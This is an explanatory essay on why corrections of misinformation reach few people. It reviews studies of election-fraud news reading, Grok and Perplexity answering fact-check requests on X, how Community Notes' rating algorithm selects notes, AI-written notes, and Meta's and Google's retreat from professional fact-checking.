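About 43% of the fraud articles that Biden supporters read challenged the claims, compared with 19% for Trump supporters. Judging roughly from the averages, if Trump supporters had read as many fraud articles as Biden supporters did, but with their own mix of coverage, they would have seen 6.4 challenging articles instead of 3.5. If they had read their usual 18 articles with the Biden supporters' mix, they would have seen 7.8. Reaching the Biden supporters' average of 14.3 would take both changes. The mix depends heavily on outlets. Untrustworthy sites supplied 53% of the fraud articles that Trump supporters read and 9% of those that Biden supporters read.

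This suggests that a correction would reach some Trump supporters if the outlets they already use published it, since readers don't seem to skip corrections in the outlets they use. More corrections in The Washington Post would mostly reach people who have already seen several.

"Avoidance" may be too strong a word for what the records show. Someone who read about football instead of vote counts may have been avoiding bad news about their candidate, or may have preferred football. The records also leave out social media and television. A Trump supporter who heard about fraud every day from Trump's own posts, and never opened an article about it, would appear in the data as someone who had seen nothing on the subject. Such people see the false claim in posts but miss the correction in articles, which is worse than seeing neither.

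An earlier study of the 2016 election, published in 2020 by Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, had similar results. According to Lavigne and colleagues, it found that visits to untrustworthy websites are rare and concentrated among small groups with extreme preferences, and that fact-checks often miss the people who most need them.

Lavigne and colleagues conclude that false beliefs about fraud persist because corrections, though effective, don't reach people. The evidence for poor reach is good, but their experiment suggests that wider reach would have solved only part of the problem. A fall of 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 4 is about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Even if every Trump supporter had read the Associated Press article, most of the difference between the two camps would have remained. Reading ten or twenty such articles might do more, but nobody has tested that.

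People would also have needed to see fact-checks repeatedly for any effect to last, since the effects shrink within weeks. Around the 2022 midterm elections, Biden supporters saw an average of 2.8 challenging articles and Trump supporters saw 1.0.

### Asking Grok

Chatbots might reach people who would never visit a fact-checking site. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply to any post and get a public answer, usually within minutes. The AI search company Perplexity has run a similar account. Indicator's *Grok is this true* found that the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X was some version of "is this true?"

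Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to collect every English-language request for a fact-check that X users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. Their total has changed from draft to draft. It was almost 1.4 million in the version that Indicator described and 1,671,841 in February 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the newest draft, from September 2026, gives 1,555,275. Some of the requests were jokes.

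On X, the people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. People seem to choose a bot partly by its politics. If X simply had more Republicans who like asking questions, we would expect Perplexity's users there to lean Republican too.

The most hopeful sign in these data is that Republicans chose to use Grok as a fact-checker. In the election-fraud study, by contrast, Trump supporters made up 39% of the people but only 16% of the views of challenging articles. Grok's ratings didn't simply favor Republicans, since both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

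The quality of the answers is harder to judge. In the newest draft, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3, the model of the time, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in an earlier draft, which covered 100 posts. There, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's bot 57.7%, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly did better than the public bot. If the 57.9% comes from one of those versions, it may overstate the quality of the answers that users got on X.

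Professionals agreed with each other less than 60% of the time, which suggests that many of these posts were hard to classify and limits how much agreement can be expected from the bots. In the February draft, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. For 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. For the remaining third, the ratings differed but didn't directly contradict each other.

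Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. A bot's reputation with one party may therefore make some people more likely to ask it for fact-checks and others more likely to discount its answers.

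To learn how many people see the bots' answers on X, someone has to count views.

### How few people see the answers

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined views and engagement for a random sample of 169,137 Grok replies from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. They conclude that the main reader is usually the person who asked.

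Half of the replies had at least 44 views. If the same held for all 1.56 million requests in the newest count, the answers had at least 34 million views in total. That figure counts views rather than people, and many probably came from users already arguing in the same thread, but some bystanders do see a correction they didn't ask for.

People who see a post tend to see the fact-check late. Requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post, by which time those who saw it early had usually moved on. The answer also appears among the replies, which casual readers may never reach.

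The share of users who have asked Grok for something only once is uncertain, and could be far below the 76.8% that Bobek and colleagues report for their sample. They call the bot's adoption "widespread but shallow", which is doubtful because a random sample of replies catches only some of each person's requests. If the sample contained one reply in 20, for example, and every user had asked ten times, about 79% of the users in the sample would still appear only once.

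Only a minority of requests to Grok are for fact-checks. Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim and 36.6% as general requests for information. Renault and colleagues put fact-checking at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The studies covered different months and languages and probably defined fact-checking differently.

### Claims that nobody else checks

Grok increases the number of claims that get checked more than the number of people who see each check. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of messages from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, or told it to fact-check a post. Dropping deleted posts and replies within conversations left 29,294 posts that at least one person had questioned. They looked up each post in Community Notes' public records.

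By October, 84.4% of these posts had no Community Note, not even one that X had kept hidden, and only 3.3% had a note that ordinary users could see. Posts with many likes were somewhat more likely to have a visible note, but posts with one still received only 5.3% of the likes. Grok answered about 30 requests for every post that had a visible note. Its median answer took 59 seconds, while the median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

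Since June 2024, X has also let all users request a Community Note (*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, 2026). Of the posts in Bobek and colleagues' sample that people asked Grok about, only 11.2% had received a request for a note and 4.9% had received a note. After controlling for other differences, posts that drew many questions to Grok were no more likely than others to end up with a helpful note.

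Grok gave a clear true-or-false verdict on 19,042 of the posts Wack and Warren studied, and called 51.4% of those true. By contrast, only 8% of the verdicts were "true" in a collection of about 118,000 professional fact-checks by 39 organisations. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and whose verdicts were "true" 73.7% of the time. Journalists who choose which claims to check look for false ones, but the public often wants to know whether something surprising really happened.

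Confirming a true post is useful, since most of the benefit of the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment came from true headlines.

The 51.4% is the share of posts that Grok itself judged true, so its accuracy depends on Grok's. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model that searches the web. Excluding posts the model couldn't resolve, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of Grok's "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements instead would lower the share judged true only to 50.2%.

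Two bots can both be too ready to rate posts as true, though. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports an earlier finding by Renault and colleagues that Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading. If Grok made that mistake on a quarter of all false posts, and never called a true post false, only about 35% of the posts people asked about would be true. Even on that pessimistic assumption, people ask about true posts much more often than professional fact-checkers write about them.

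The answers were also hard to verify. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### Whether Grok replaces something better

Some people may be asking Grok instead of requesting or writing a Community Note. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project later activity on Community Notes. In the three months after Grok arrived, the numbers of requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection.

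If Grok caused the fall, it could have reduced the total audience for corrections while increasing their number. A visible note is shown to everyone who sees the post from then on, whereas the typical Grok answer gets 44 views. But the evidence that Grok caused the fall is weak. A projection from three months of data can go wrong for many reasons, and everyone on X got Grok at once, so there was no comparison group. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop and say they can't show Grok caused it.

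When demand is high, Grok now answers only paying subscribers. Wack and Warren say this restriction did not apply when they collected their data.

### Who asks, and about whose claims

How self-selection limits the effect of fact-checks on beliefs depends on who requests them and why. Perhaps only people with an unusual interest in news ask. Perhaps people ask mainly about their opponents' claims, hoping to use the results against them. Or they may sincerely want to know whether a claim is true, whoever made it. A partisan who checks only the other side's posts, for instance, could learn which of those are false and still believe her own side's false claims.

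The best evidence against the ammunition theory is that both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about posts by Republicans. If people mainly wanted to embarrass the other side, Republicans should have asked more about Democrats. But this comparison doesn't account for which posts people see. Imagine a Republican whose feed is 80% Republican posts and 20% Democratic ones, and who asks Grok about six Republican posts and four Democratic ones. He asks more about his own side, but he is still 2.7 times as likely to ask about any given Democratic post as a Republican one. Ruling out this pattern would require data on which posts each person had seen.

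Whatever his motive, a Republican who asks for fact-checks of Republican posts will get some corrections of claims that suit his side, which is more than most Trump supporters got from the news in 2020.

The even split between true and false posts is consistent with sincere doubt but doesn't prove it, because opponents' claims could also be true half the time. Wack and Warren had an LLM judge whether each request was sincere, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. This estimate is uncertain because most of the requests are a bare "is this true?", so the model had to guess the tone from the post above. When they removed the insincere requests, the share of posts that Grok judged true rose slightly, to 53.2%.

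In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 12.5% of all requests asked Grok to take part in a debate. The share was higher among people who appeared more than once (18.6%) than among the rest (10.3%). Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, found evidence that corrections made through an AI may involve less hostility between users.

Most requests seem to come from sincere doubt, though a sizeable minority are mockery or point-scoring. The requests concentrate on politics, economics and current events. These studies cover only the people who ask, and nobody has measured how many others saw the same posts, believed them and scrolled on, so the studies can't show that chatbots reach beyond an interested minority. The election-fraud records suggest that many people are uninterested, since about half of the people in them opened no article on the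 biggest political story of the season.

Even an interested person has little reason to ask about a post that seems obviously right, so people who confidently believe a false claim are the least likely to request a fact-check. Similarly, in Sah and colleagues' experiment with advisers, people whose adviser sounded confident were the least willing to pay to learn whether the adviser was any good. A chatbot that waits for a question will mostly miss confident believers, however accurate its answers become, unless somebody else in the thread asks and the believers happen to read the reply.

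## Corrections shown to people who did not ask

By attaching a correction to the post that makes the claim, a platform can reach people who would never ask for a fact-check. Fact-checkers' own websites reach few of these people. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking site.

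Somebody then has to choose which corrections appear. On X, users do this through Community Notes.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Enrolled users write notes on posts, and other enrolled users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the first pilot, in 2021, a note passed if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group of like-minded raters could therefore pass any note that suited them.

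Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the system's original name), describe the model that replaced this rule. For each rater and each note, it predicts a rating:

predicted rating = μ + g + h + v × s

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and g is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is v and the note's slant is s, so v × s is positive when the two lean the same way. The last term, h, is how helpful people find the note after allowing for the other terms. X shows a note if h is at least 0.40, s is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

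The model has no data on anyone's politics. It starts with a huge, mostly empty table of ratings and adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible. This is called matrix factorisation, because it replaces the table (a matrix) with a few numbers for each row and column. On X, the viewpoint numbers closely match raters' politics, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters.

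Suppose 90 left-leaning raters (v = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (v = 1) rate two notes, and that μ + g is 0.3 for all of them.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Slant (s) | Helpfulness (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings exactly. A vote would favour Note A, but X would show only Note B.

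The example leaves out a penalty that keeps notes with few ratings from appearing. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine neutral ratings to every note. This multiplies h by k ÷ (k + 9), where k is the number of real ratings. Note B would therefore need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and even a note that everybody found helpful would need 12.

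This caution keeps many good notes hidden. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in X's main model, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more ratings, because raters move on. X published only 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that people and software wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or 11%.

### What a note does to a post

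Twitter (now X) tested notes by showing them to a random subset of users during normal use. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked there, report that people who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. In a separate survey experiment, notes the model had selected made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's main claim. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

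Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured the effect on posts instead of individual users. They followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, 6,757 of which received a visible note. They compared each of these with a combination of posts without a visible note, whose views, likes and reposts had followed the same course until the note appeared.

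After a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than its comparison, but only 13.5% fewer views. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were 12%, 13% and 5.5%, because most of the activity came before the note. The speed of the note made a great difference:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% |
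| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

In the same data, the average post with a note had 2.73 million views, and by the study's estimates about a million of those came after the note appeared. So about 37% of the views of these posts came with a correction attached. That is far higher than the 5% in the earlier hypothetical example, but it covers only posts that got a note, and few do. For instance, 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about got one.

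Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect, a 62% fall in reposts after a note appeared. The effect grew from about 25% in the first month of their data to 70% in the last, June 2024. The odds that authors would delete their posts also doubled. But the median note took 18 hours to appear, and posts with notes typically got half of their early reposts within about six hours.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. Applied to X's past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39%. Notes that X also published would have appeared sooner, but only by a median of 0.9 hours. When X asked randomly chosen users to rate the notes, 86% of their ratings of the extra notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for the notes X published. However,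 under this rule a small group of accounts could more easily get a bad note published.

Another remedy is to contact people afterwards. Meta, which has run its own version of Community Notes since 2025, notifies people who reposted or commented on a post before it got a note. This misses people who saw the post but didn't repost or comment on it.

### When software writes the notes

X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025, but human users still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one such program from November 2025 to January 2026. For posts that users had flagged, it searched for evidence with a Grok model and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. The program wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 users rated the notes.

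| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Shown on X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score, all ratings | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average helpfulness score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed fewer of the AI notes, probably because most of them came late. The program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Late notes get fewer ratings, and the penalty then lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. With those ratings, X would also have shown slightly more of them, but that difference could easily be chance.

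Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but they estimate the advantage at about 10 points on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters and only 1 point among right-leaning ones. Raters said that the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. They also marked the AI notes "not needed" more often, frequently because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion.

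These results may not carry over to other programs or other posts. Li and Bakker tested only one program. It wrote no note on about 36% of the posts it received, because it found no problem or not enough evidence, so the comparison leaves out human notes on those posts. The program's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and it had little or none on posts about AI-generated content. The raters were volunteers, who may care more about sources than ordinary readers do, and they judged whether notes were helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether they were true.

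AI notes have nevertheless become common on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. To prevent a flood of bad notes, X limits how many each AI writer can submit based on its net success rate. A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

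Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs X, argue that AI notes add to the human ones. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Some of the 42% might have got a human note if AI hadn't written one first, but the large rise in the total suggests that most would not have.

### A chatbot among other people

Corrections can also come from an AI in the conversation. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. In each of three rounds, participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement, read three responses to it, and could then change their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control group, but in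 the treatment group one came from a chatbot, which tailored its argument to the news sources and style of reasoning that a model predicted the person would prefer.

Beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points with a single unrequested message from the chatbot, and by 0.10 points without it. The difference of 0.25 is equivalent to about 6 points on a 100-point scale.

Participants then chose three people or bots to follow. About 70% of those who had seen the chatbot followed it at least once, and more than half of these followed it in all three rounds. Even excluding the chatbot, the accounts that the treatment group followed had more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed. This may partly be because everyone in the treatment group had a chatbot, which could have made the other people in the network more accurate too.

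Proma and colleagues told the chatbot whether each statement was true, so the experiment doesn't show how well an AI would correct beliefs when it has to work out the truth itself. It also doesn't show that tailoring the message helped, since no group saw a chatbot with a standard message. Participants gave their ratings straight after the message, so some of the effect would probably have faded within weeks, as it does with other fact-checks.

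### Fact-checks that keep arriving

One way to counter the fading is to keep sending corrections. In South Africa, Jeremy Bowles and colleagues encouraged people to follow fact-checks sent over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, as short texts or podcasts. Participants absorbed much of the content. They also got better at recognising false political and health claims that the fact-checks had not covered, especially if they received the short texts.

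This is more useful than correcting one claim at a time, because fact-checkers will never reach most false claims. But the researchers gave people a reason to keep paying attention. A news organisation that started the same service would have to persuade people to subscribe, and those who agreed would probably be people who already like fact-checks. A platform can avoid this problem because it already has users.

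### Who controls what people see

Until January 2025, Meta paid professional organisations to fact-check posts on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. It then announced that it would end the American programme and introduce Community Notes, using X's published algorithm as a starting point.

Under the professional programme, which continues in other countries, Meta can show a false post to fewer people and stop recommending it. A note has no such consequences. But notes can appear on politicians' posts and on opinions, which Meta exempts from professional fact-checking.

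In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that notes could replace professional fact-checking there. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, wants Meta to keep both. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites media reports that Meta renewed fact-checkers' contracts abroad for 2026 with less money.

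According to Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Meta says that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a Community Note in July 2026. Its 1.4 million contributors have produced only slightly more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Both findings can be true, because a few notes on very popular posts can reach a large audience while most false posts have none.

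In June 2025 Google also announced that it was phasing out the fact-checkers' verdicts it had shown in search results for years. It displayed them using the ClaimReview tags that the Squash project relied on. Google kept Fact Check Explorer, a separate tool for searching fact-checks, but people have to know about it and choose to use it.

### The case for default labels and the worry about power

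The case for showing corrections by default is that they work even on people who would never look for them. In Twitter's randomised test, the notes changed what ordinary users shared during normal browsing.

The objection is that a company with hundreds of millions of users would be deciding what counts as true, which many people reject whatever the company decides. In Baxter, Coleman and colleagues' *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's designers give this distrust as a main reason for letting users decide instead.

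*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that such a system gives discretion to users instead of the platform. Outsiders can largely check this on X, because the company publishes the code and the ratings. But X still sets the threshold and decides who may rate, and its software now writes half of the notes that appear. Raters can reject those notes, but they can only approve notes that have already been written. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal for AI-written notes, had warned that the system could become a new version of top-down fact-checking.

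Requiring agreement also keeps many accurate notes from being shown. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. On 74% of those posts, users never saw the note. Baxter and Coleman reply that a note one side finds unfair won't inform that side and may damage trust in all the other notes. Their first claim is doubtful, because people can apparently learn from a correction they don't much like. In Wojcik and colleagues' survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the selected notes helpful, yet the notes changed beliefs in both parties by similar amounts.

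Requiring two camps to agree on a note does little to protect smaller groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that even the models X has added since represent each person's viewpoint with a single number. A single number suits a country whose main division is between left and right. Where people also divide by language, religion or ethnicity, two majority groups could agree on a misleading note about a minority. An expert told the Oversight Board that the model might learn to divide people by their opinion of a football star, if that best explained their ratings of notes.

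The objection to platform power is much stronger against hiding posts than against labelling them. A label leaves the post up and lets readers judge the evidence, whereas a demoted post reaches fewer people, and the rest can't tell what they missed. Platforms already decide what users see when they rank a feed, so a note under a post adds little to their power, provided that the rule for choosing notes is public and outsiders can test it. X comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Meta has said it plans to publish data similar to X's, but the Oversight Board did not have Meta's data when it wrote its opinion in March 2026.

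Default labels make the public dependent on companies that can withdraw them. Meta ended its American programme and Google dropped its labels without anyone else's consent, and X could do the same with Community Notes. Fact-checkers can't reach as many people on their own, and losing Meta's money makes it harder for them to produce checks. Fewer checks would also hurt Community Notes, because professional fact-checks are among the sources they cite most.
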